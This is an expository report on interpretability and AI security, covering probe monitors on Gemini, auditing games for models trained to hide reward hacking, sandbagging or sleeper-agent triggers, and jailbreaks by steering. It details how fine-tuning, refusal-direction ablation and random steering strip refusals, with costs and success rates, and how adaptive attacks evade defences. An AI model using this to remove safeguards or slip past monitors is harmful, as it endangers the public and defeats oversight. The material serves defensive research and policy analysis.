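Cybersecurity is a harder test for a monitor because an attacker's request for help can look much like a defender's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect harmful cybersecurity prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the monitors Google has deployed on Gemini.

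Long prompts were especially hard for the probes. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once. If a probe averages its scores over a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful passage of 900 tokens gets only 0.1% of the weight. The basic linear probe, trained on short prompts, missed 99.1% of the attacks in long ones. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt has more tokens that could trigger a false alarm, and one probe that worked this way flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

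The researchers chose a probe that takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although they had trained it only on short prompts. Training on long prompts would have cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with language models instructed to act as monitors. In their overall error measure, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The chosen probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the cheaper Flash Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

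In Google's system, unlike Anthropic's, the probe decides the clear cases in both directions, and a language model decides the uncertain ones. When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

This probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If 100 of every million requests were attacks, as in the example above, it would flag about 7,100 requests, of which 91 would be attacks. If the probe were used alone, almost 99% of its alarms would be false. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

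Neither company's monitor requires much understanding of the model. The developers need labelled examples and access to activations, but they don't have to know how the model represents harm or why the probe works. Monitors that offer more insight can be less accurate. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI agents that decide when to use software tools, compared probes on raw activations with probes on sparse autoencoder features. The raw probes predicted the agents' decisions better on every reported measure, in both GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers still preferred the features for fields such as finance, where someone may have to explain an alarm afterwards. Barez and colleagues describe a more ambitious monitor that would trace how features influence one another and stop the model when it detects a dangerous chain, but they present it as an illustration, not a system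 in use.

### Auditing models for hidden behaviour

Auditors, unlike monitors, haven't been told what to look for. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a secret behaviour and ask people who don't know the secret to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such games from 2025. In one, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have, and conceal, the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers. Three of four teams found the objective. In the other, Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperformed, and black-box access was not enough.

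These results are encouraging for defenders, but a game with four teams can't show how much any one tool contributed, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human players with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained the model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses per investigation.

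With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box ones that used another model to generate many varied prompts, which raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The worst tool, which steered the model towards honesty, reduced success to 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

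White-box tools were very useful in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation but showed it only when discussing specific laws. Through conversation alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance led it to ask the right questions, and it succeeded in 8. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. But with each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

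The agent also failed to make good use of the evidence it had. A model that cheated on programming tasks had active features related to competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might use the same tools better, so the results don't show the most that internals could contribute.

### What internals add to behavioural tests

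A secret behaviour that researchers have just trained into a model may be unusually easy to detect by examining the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, citing evidence that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model's representations. A fairer test would use behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind. They collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary models and changed the prompts to find its causes. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The original parameter names, "max" and "min", had apparently misled it, because it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after they were changed to "a" and "b".

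The researchers then showed another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would affect the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use one of three tools for reading the target model's activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for both target models in the main test, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. An overnight search for better ways to use the tools didn't help either.

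The tools' output changed the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better, but misleading or missing information cancelled out the gains. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but didn't show that one caused the other. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered behaviour.

This is strong evidence against a general benefit from these three tools, but it leaves out much of interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predictor only to read activations, because a predictor that could intervene could nearly run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test therefore doesn't cover steering. Barez and colleagues cite this same study when they say that mechanistic tools don't yet give automated agents clear gains, so their statement isn't independent confirmation.

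Access to a model's internals may help auditors more when the model doesn't explain its own behavior faithfully. *Pando* (2026) tests this by comparing models that explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When explanations were faithful, prompting alone matched or beat every white-box method. When they were misleading or absent, some white-box methods helped, notably gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input affected the output. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar pattern in an audit of medical models with planted biases. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often a black-box auditor found it, with a correlation of 0.79. The value of white-box tools varied with the bias, as all three tested helped uncover racial bias, but one of them, steering, made age bias harder to uncover.

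These results support a narrower version of Hobbhahn's argument from necessity: auditors need internals mainly when a model's words and behaviour don't reveal the problem. Barez and colleagues give the example of sleeper agents, models that behave well in standard tests and badly when a trigger appears. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could question such a model for a long time without finding the bad behaviour, but researchers have detected sleeper agents from their activations.

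Tools that examine a model's internals can also make an auditor too confident. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) tested four oracles on models trained to keep a secret word. The oracles answered correctly between 17% and 65% of the time, and current oracles don't give reliable confidence estimates, so an auditor can't easily tell which answers to believe. Barez and colleagues warn that an auditor who examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception could have missed one in the other 70%. They recommend that auditors report how much they examined and confirm their conclusions with behavioural tests.

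### An audit that is also an attack

Some audits use attackers' methods. *Breaking Bad* reports an audit of eight open-weight models from the Llama, GPT-oss, Qwen and Phi families. The researchers steered each model's activations along directions for unsafe behaviour, searched for the most effective steering strength, and had a language model judge the answers to a set of harmful requests. Llama 3.3 70B gave jailbroken answers to up to 91% of the requests with one steering method and 83% with another, while GPT-oss-120B resisted both.

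Ordinary prompts might have shown both models refusing, but steering revealed that one could be made to comply much more easily. A company choosing an open-weight model, or a developer comparing two versions before release, could use such results. But an attacker can also learn from them which model to download and which method to use on it, and the study warns of dual-use risks. In Hobbhahn's terms, the audit is closer to research on a more dangerous virus than to a broad vaccine, because the auditor has to make the attack work to measure the weakness.

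The resistance of GPT-oss-120B is also weaker evidence than the failure of Llama 3.3. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but GPT-oss-120B was tested against only two attacks and may be vulnerable to others.

### Repairing a model

When an audit finds a problem, the developer can try to correct the model itself. The knowledge editing described earlier changes individual facts, while other methods aim to remove a whole subject. Barez and colleagues describe one called PISCES, which uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features associated with an unwanted concept, such as bomb-making. It then edits the parts of the MLP weights that produce those features to suppress the concept, and leaves the other weights unchanged.

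This kind of repair could limit misuse of open-weight models where monitoring cannot, because an attacker with a private copy can leave out the monitor, but the edited weights come with the download. If the edit had really removed the dangerous knowledge, the model could not provide it even after an attacker removed refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that erasure methods such as PISCES may leave some of the capability accessible through certain prompts, with no sign that anything has gone wrong.

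## The case that it changes little for either side

On the third view, an interpretability finding matters only if it lets attackers or defenders do something that was previously impossible or noticeably harder, and few findings have done that so far. People had removed models' refusals before anyone published a refusal direction, and most of a developer's safeguards work without any knowledge of how the model represents harm.

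### Fine-tuning came first

In 2023, three groups showed that a little further training can undo a model's refusal training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, trained the largest Llama 2 chat model on harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, so they needed only one GPU. They spent less than $200, including on generating the examples. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, puts their dataset at about 5,000 pairs. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model refused 5, with no loss on two tests of general ability.

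Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) needed far fewer examples. In *Shadow Alignment*, they fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations on 100 examples each, using about an hour of GPU time. They tested the models on 200 questions from categories left out of the training. The original models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions, and the fine-tuned models to between 98% and 99.5%.

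Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, needed only ten examples and less than $0.20 to do the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of its answers that received the highest harmfulness score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. The researchers never had the model's weights. They uploaded their examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which did the training. Even fine-tuning on a popular dataset of harmless instructions raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8%, so a customer could weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

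All these models are now obsolete, but fine-tuning still weakens the safeguards of newer ones. Microsoft (2026) reports that training on a single prompt removed the safeguards of 15 open-weight models, including GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 12B. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes using specially prepared harmless examples to weaken refusal in 16 models, including closed models from the Gemini and GPT families.

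These newer results weaken one argument that interpretability helps attackers, because some kinds of fine-tuning now work without examples of harmful answers, just as directional ablation does.

Fine-tuning may also work where removing a direction fails. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes safety training that resisted a new attempt at abliteration. Fine-tuning on 400 conversations undid the training, even when all the conversations were harmless. This may be because the safety training had changed the weights only slightly, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

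### The two methods on the same models

Volkov compared fine-tuning Llama 3 with removing its refusal direction, using edited weights from Arditi and colleagues for the latter. Standard fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50, not counting the training examples. Arditi and colleagues had put the cost of their edit at under $5. The original model complied with 7% of requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. Fine-tuning raised this to 96%, and removing the direction raised it to 100%.

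Fine-tuning had also come to require less compute without any help from interpretability. Volkov estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and attributes the decline to better algorithms. Most of the algorithms he describes make training more efficient without using knowledge of how a model represents refusal.

A more recent comparison gives less support to the view that interpretability changes little. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, applied both methods to six open models. Harmful examples made up 2% of the fine-tuning data. The table gives each model's refusal rate on harmful requests, followed by its average relative loss on seven tests of general ability, both as percentages.

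| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, fine-tuned | Refusals, direction removed | Ability lost, fine-tuned | Ability lost, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 99.4 | 24.6 | 38.7 | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4 | 24.9 | 9.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5 | 50.8 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 81.2 | 34.8 | 70.6 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 45.4 | 21.7 | 26.2 | 14.3 | 1.1 |
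| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 39.3 | 28.8 | 26.5 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

Fine-tuning and removing the direction each eliminated more refusals on three of the six models, so neither was clearly better at making models comply. But fine-tuning reduced the models' general ability by 13.4% on average, while removing the direction reduced it by only 2.2%. Halloran also had the altered models write jailbreaks against other models. Those with the direction removed did better than the fine-tuned ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, and in six of the 12 the fine-tuned model did worse than the unaltered original.

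If this result held generally, interpretability would have given attackers something new, a model that complies and is still capable. But Halloran used only one fine-tuning recipe, and other researchers' fine-tuning has reduced capability much less. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, its average score on six general tests fell only from 55.8 to 55.1. A skilled attacker could probably have fine-tuned Halloran's models with less damage, though a less skilled one might well do no better than Halloran.

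### Models that never learned to refuse

Developers of open-weight models often publish the base model, which has been trained on text but not to act as an assistant or to refuse requests. It contains much the same knowledge of chemistry or programming as the chat model built from it. If anyone can download the base model, removing refusal from the chat model doesn't make new knowledge available. In 2024, Volkov wrote that most open-weight models had no safety training.

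Yang and colleagues argue that attackers still have a reason to target the chat model, because it follows instructions better than the base model and is therefore easier to misuse. An attacker could fine-tune the base model into an assistant, and they cite research in which 1,000 examples were enough to teach a model to follow instructions. But fine-tuning takes more work than downloading a chat model and removing its refusals.

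The base-model argument is weaker for recent reasoning models, which gain some of their ability to solve hard problems from training that comes after the base model. It also doesn't apply when a developer publishes only the chat model.

### Random directions

If random interference also makes a model comply, some of the harm attributed to interpretability may come from access to its internals alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested this by adding a random steering vector to the residual stream at one layer. They then counted harmful answers to the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, treating incoherent answers as safe. The models complied with none before steering, and random steering raised the rate to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Across 1,000 random directions and all 100 requests, the average was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B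 and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that removing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in Qwen3 8B and 14B. The results probably differ because the two operations change the activations by different amounts. In d dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is typically about 1/√d of the vector's length. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so ablating one random direction removes a component about 1/64, or 1.6%, as long as the activation. Korznikov and colleagues added a vector 75% as long as the average activation. A change that large can disrupt refusal even if its direction wasn't chosen to do so, although the model's MMLU score fell by less than one percentage point.

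Knowing what a direction means didn't help much in these experiments. Steering with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features also produced an average compliance rate of 4.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the most effective features had innocuous labels. Trial and error helped more. Combining random vectors that had each worked on one harmful request raised compliance on the other requests from 5.7% to 63.4% in Falcon3 7B, but it made steering less effective in Qwen2.5 32B.

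An attacker who can change a model's activations can do some damage without understanding them. But pushing activations in a typical random direction fails on about 95% of requests, while ablating the refusal direction makes many models comply with most of them. Understanding activations therefore makes changing them much more effective for an attacker, even if fine-tuning is another way to make the model comply.

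Access sometimes depends on interpretability research. Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran a public service that let users steer Llama 3.1 8B with labelled features, and Korznikov and colleagues also obtained harmful answers through it. Users could change the model's activations only because interpretability researchers had developed steering and Goodfire had built a product from it.

### Whether defenders need it

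Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is the best-known advocate of the claim that interpretability changes little for defenders. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he reviewed the ways the field was supposed to make AI safer and found nearly all of them weak. He argued that people who want to achieve something with interpretability could probably do it better without it, and that using interpretability to audit models for deception was out of reach.

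Much of what defenders do fits his argument. Refusal training uses examples and ratings, and many monitors read only the conversation. Defences against harmful fine-tuning can also rely on examples. When Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of safe refusals to the 100 harmful examples they used to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the highest harmfulness score fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can add such examples to every customer's data without knowing anything about the model's internals, though in this test the model was still much less safe than the original.

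Some later evidence also supports Segerie. Black-box tools performed best in the auditing tests by Sheshadri and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading activations, and none improved predictions of what a model would do.

The strongest evidence against him is that Anthropic and Google now use findings from probes in their monitoring systems. But these probes require very little understanding of the model, so their success shows that reading internals is useful, not how much defenders gain from explaining them. Auditing models for deception is no longer entirely out of reach, since researchers have detected sleeper agents from their activations, but the researchers had built those models themselves.

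The refusal direction is also a problem for Segerie's argument. It is one of the clearest cases in which studying a model's internals led to a practical method, and it most obviously helps people who want to remove safeguards.

### Who can do it, and who does

Even if fine-tuning and directional ablation removed refusals equally well, more people might use ablation. Fine-tuning requires someone to prepare examples and choose training settings, and a poor choice can damage the model. A tool that finds and removes a direction automatically might be easier to use. Suppose 1,000 people want a model without refusals, 50 of them can fine-tune one, and 300, including those 50, can run an automatic tool. Publishing the tool would increase the number who can make such a model from 50 to 300, even though fine-tuning could already produce one.

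Easier tools may add far fewer people who can obtain an altered model than people who can make one. If any of the original 50 uploads a fine-tuned model, all 1,000 can download it. According to Volkov, the result of fine-tuning can fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of the model. Easier tools would then matter mainly by making altered versions appear sooner and for more models. One case suggests that people prefer the easier method, abliteration. Volkov notes that a good jailbroken version of Llama 3 70B appeared publicly within 20 days, and the one he cites was abliterated, even though fine-tuning was already cheap.

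An experiment could measure how much difference directional ablation makes. Researchers would recruit people with similar skills, give them the same models, time and computing budget, and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups could use fine-tuning, base models and prompts, but only one could also use directional ablation. The researchers would compare how many people in each group produced a compliant model, how long it took them, and how capable the model remained. They would need to run the test separately with beginners and experts, since the method might help only one of them.

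Existing comparisons cover part of this. *Ablating Safety* (2026) sets out a protocol for comparing several ways of removing alignment, along with base models and ordinary prompts, on the same tests of security skills and general ability. Halloran also held the models constant. But a comparison run by experts can't show what a beginner could do with each method. The defenders' side needs a matching experiment, in which teams with equal budgets protect or audit the same model with and without interpretability tools. If neither experiment found much difference, the view that interpretability changes little would be right about current methods.

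## Does the knowledge work without the weights, and on other models?

Someone who knows how a model represents refusal can remove it only if they can also read and change that model's activations or weights. So the three positions disagree first about who can act on a finding and whether something learned from an open model also works on a closed one.

### Four kinds of access

| Model | What an attacker can read | What an attacker can change | What the developer can still do |
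|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Weights and activations | Both, in a private copy | Improve the next release |
| Closed, reached through a service | Answers, and sometimes token probabilities | Only the prompt | Monitor activations and repair the model for every user |
| Closed, with fine-tuning for customers | Answers of the fine-tuned model | The weights, but only through training examples | Monitor and repair, screen the examples, withdraw the fine-tuned model |
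| Closed, with stolen weights | Weights and activations | Both, in a private copy | Monitor and repair its own service, but not the stolen copy |

The developer of an open-weight model has to finish its safeguards before release, because people can keep using the old version even if the developer publishes a corrected one later. The attacker therefore acts after the developer. They can study the finished model, including any repairs, and try as many edits as they like in private.

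When someone finds a jailbreak for a closed model, the developer can retrain the model or add a monitor, and the change reaches every user at once. The developer can also see the attempts and close the attacker's account.

A fine-tuning service lets customers change a closed model's weights without seeing them, which is how Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. But customers supply only text, and the training algorithm determines how the weights change. Knowing the refusal direction is therefore of little direct use to an attacker, who can't subtract it from the model. The developer can read the activations of every fine-tuned model and could use the direction to check whether a customer's training has weakened refusal.

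A thief who steals a closed model's weights can do anything possible with an open-weight model, including running it without monitors. Fewer people benefit than from an open release unless the thief publishes the weights, and running a very large model requires expensive hardware. The thief can also use the exact copy to test prompts before using them against the service that other people still rely on. This advantage lasts only until the developer replaces the model.

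### Why a chat user can't edit activations

A chat service receives text and returns text, while the model's activations are computed on the developer's servers. Directional ablation changes those activations between layers, so a user can't apply it through the chat. The user also can't calculate the refusal direction for that model, because the calculation requires activations that the service doesn't return.

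A user can still influence the activations through the prompt. Arditi and colleagues found that a string of apparent nonsense reduced activity along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. An attacker could look for text with a similar effect on an open model and then send it to a closed one. This is the main remaining way to use interpretability to attack a closed model, and it works only if the two models respond to the text similarly.

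### Why text transfers more easily than activations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why an attack through the input can carry over to another model when an attack on the activations can't. It considers two networks that always give the same output but represent the input differently inside.

Suppose the first network represents an input as (3, 1) and outputs the first number, 3. The second network's representations are the same but rotated by 90 degrees, so it represents the input as (−1, 3) and outputs the second number, which is also 3. An attacker who adds (2, 0) to the first network's representation raises its output to 5. Adding (2, 0) to the second network's representation gives (1, 3), so its output is still 3.

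If the attacker instead finds an input that the first network represents as (5, 1), the second network represents it as (−1, 5), and both output 5. The attack on the representation can also work on the second network, but only if the attacker knows about the rotation and adds (0, 2) instead of (2, 0).

Real models have thousands of dimensions, which makes an accidental match very unlikely. If the rotation between two networks is random and their representations have H dimensions, the best attack on the first network has no effect on the second on average. The typical effect, in either direction, is about √(2/(πH)) as large as the effect on the first network, or about 1.2% for 4,096 dimensions.

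Two real language models don't give identical outputs, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Image changes that fooled one classifier usually fooled the others too, but changes to internal representations that fooled one had little or no effect on the others. They then attacked eight language models with soft prompts, which are learned vectors fed to the model in place of ordinary tokens. These could jailbreak the model they were made for but overwhelmingly failed on others, except where the two models' representations were closely aligned.

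Text attacks worked better, but not reliably. The researchers optimised strings of text against pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tested them on 14 others. The same string could work for every request to one model and for none to another.

Text attacks developed on open models have also worked on commercial ones. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 attack in which Zou and colleagues optimised prompts on open models and used them to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude and other services. The attack used gradients, so it shows that an open model can help someone attack a closed one, but it doesn't show that interpretability adds to that help.

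Interpretability may help explain when such attacks transfer. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It also measured the similarity of each pair of models by checking whether both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their activations. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models were similar. Every very similar pair shared more than a few jailbreaks, though some dissimilar pairs also shared many.

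Angell and colleagues then made some pairs of models more similar by training one to imitate the other's answers to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks transferred better afterwards. This is a concern for closed models because anyone can collect their answers to harmless prompts. But the imitated models were open and had no service monitoring their use, so the result may overstate how well the approach would work against a commercial system.

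### Identical training, different jailbreaks

Two models can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks even if their developers trained them in the same way. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models with a billion parameters each. The models came from 25 datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset that differed in the random starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers safety-trained each pretrained model in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples.

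They sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. The table compares pairs of models. A prompt counts as reliable if it worked on the first model in the pair at least 90% of the time.

| What the two models share | Correlation between their vulnerabilities | Success of the first model's strongest prompts on the second, relative to the first | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the second |
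|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run, data and safety training | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Data and safety training | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Safety training only | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

Most of the difference came from the pretraining run, and changing the data as well added little. Even repeating a run with the same starting weights and data order gave an average correlation of only 0.844, because small variations in the computation grew during training.

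The best jailbreak on one model may not be the best on another. Out of 91 templates, the most successful one on a model was also the most successful on a second model in 67% of pairs with the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data and safety training. An attacker only needs a template that works, though, and the strongest tenth of prompts on one model succeeded about 93% as often on a model from another run. A developer therefore couldn't protect a model simply by training it again.

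These figures depend on an automatic judge that often mistook refusals for compliance. Correcting for this lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%, but barely changed the gap between the first two rows of correlations. People who labelled answers from four of the models also found that those from the same pretraining run were more alike.

The results suggest that a closed model is more exposed if a company builds it from a public base model. An attacker could build a similar model from the same base and search it for jailbreaks. The two models would probably match less closely than the pairs in the table's first row, because those pairs also had the same safety training, which a company wouldn't necessarily publish. Models from different laboratories have even less in common than the pairs in the last row, which all had the same architecture.

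### Moving a refusal direction to another model

Chang and colleagues also tested whether one model's refusal direction works in another. They used twelve of their models, four from each of three pretraining runs on the same data. The four models from a run differed only in the order of their safety training examples. On average, ablating a model's own direction raised the share of plainly worded harmful requests it did not refuse from 26% to 94%.

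They then replaced each model's own direction with one from another model. On average, a direction from the same pretraining run worked as well as the model's own. A direction from a different run produced only 0.3% of the rise that the model's own direction did. The directions from different runs were nearly at right angles, much like the unmatched attack in the example above.

The direction worked again once the researchers rotated it. They recorded both models' activations on the same instructions, calculated the rotation that best lined them up, and applied it to the direction. The rotated direction produced 90% of the rise on average, and passed a test the researchers had fixed in advance for 11 of the 12 models. When they calculated the rotation from mismatched instructions, the direction produced only 4% of the rise. The two runs therefore seem to represent refusal in related ways,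 although Chang and colleagues caution that the rotated direction may not be the one the second model uses. How closely the rotated direction matched the second model's own directions did not predict how well it worked.

The same approach can work between models with very different designs. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used a rotation to move a refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer, to Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model. State-space models carry information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention. Ablating the rotated direction raised the attack success rate on Falcon-Mamba from 10.5% to 44.0%, compared with 41.5% for the model's own direction and 9.0% for a random one. The evidence was weaker for RWKV-6, another model without attention, where the rotated direction gave 54.7% but a random one gave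 32.3%.

Other behaviours sometimes transfer less well. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that steering vectors moved from one model to another made the second model answer in some languages but not others. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than those for language.

None of this lets an attacker edit a closed model. Calculating the rotation requires activations from both models, and anyone who has the second model's activations can usually find its refusal direction directly. An attacker who had the right direction would still need to change the model's activations or weights.

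Defenders who run several models have more to gain. Bosco and Srinivasan compared two ways of detecting harmful prompts in Falcon-Mamba when only a few labelled examples were available. One used those examples to find a direction in Falcon-Mamba, and the other used them to transfer a direction from Llama, for which many more labels were available. On kinds of harm that the few examples didn't cover, the transferred direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the other caught 62.8%, each with false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts. The benefit disappeared for kinds of harm that the examples did cover. A company replacing one model with another could transfer a direction in this way to start monitoring the new model sooner.

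### Auditors outside the company

Outside auditors of a closed model, like attackers, usually lack access to its internals because the developer controls that access. Studying an open model instead doesn't solve this, since auditors would still need the closed model's activations to transfer what they find.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than the ability to query a model through its service. With white-box access, auditors can run stronger attacks, look inside the model for explanations of its behaviour, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden capabilities. They also want auditors to see information about how the developer trained and tested the model. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest that auditors work through restricted interfaces or on the developer's premises, under legal agreements.

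Only the part about looking for explanations inside the model concerns interpretability, and the auditing tests described earlier gave mixed results on how much this helps. But auditors can't find out whether it would help with a particular closed model unless the developer lets them try.

Developers have sometimes given auditors more than ordinary access without exposing the model's internals. In 2025, for example, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the reasoning that GPT-5 writes before its answers. This reasoning can reveal plans that the final answer leaves out, but it is still text, and auditors need access to the internals to use probes or steering.

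### How far open models are behind

Directional ablation requires access to a model's internals, so the harm an attacker can do with it depends largely on how capable open models are. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap on its index of overall capability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

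For cyber tasks, the lag has been somewhat longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at 6 to 7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the lag grew after July.

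The lag gives cyber defenders time to prepare for new kinds of attack, and The Decoder reports that AISI warns a shorter lag leaves them less time. Suppose a closed model gains the ability to find a new kind of software vulnerability in January, and an open model gains it in June. For those five months, people can use that ability only through a service that can monitor them, and defenders can use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. From June, anyone who removes the open model's refusals can use that ability without restriction.

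An average lag is only a rough guide to the danger, because an open model that trails the leading models may already be capable enough for some harmful tasks. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, it did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading US models, and it helped to develop exploits without refusing. An attacker would therefore not have needed a refusal direction for these tasks.

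## Do defences built on internals hold when attackers know them?

Knowledge of a model's internals favours defenders only if the defences built on it still work once attackers know about them. Several research groups have built defences on the refusal direction, by training models to refuse without it or by watching for prompts that suppress it. These defences did well in their first tests, but harder tests have exposed weaknesses in some of them. Barez and colleagues still list robustness against attack among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability.

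### Why a fixed set of attacks proves little

The easiest way to test a defence is to count how many known jailbreaks still work against it, but an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, won't use the jailbreaks it stops. For example, a filter that blocks nonsensical text would catch every string of apparent nonsense in a test set but miss a jailbreak written in ordinary prose.

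A fixed test also tends to count one attempt per request, while a real attacker can keep trying. If a defence stopped 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) trace a series of over-optimistic evaluations of defences back to early work on image recognition. They consider adversarial training, in which developers train a model to withstand attacks, one of the few methods that have proved reliable.

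### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Adversarial training usually alternates between two steps. The developer searches for the disturbance that does most to stop the model from refusing, then adjusts the weights so that it refuses anyway. Let h be the model's activations on a harmful request, δ a disturbance added to them, and z a score for how strongly the model favours refusing over complying. The developer looks for the weights that maximise

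average over harmful requests of [ min over δ of z(h + δ) ]

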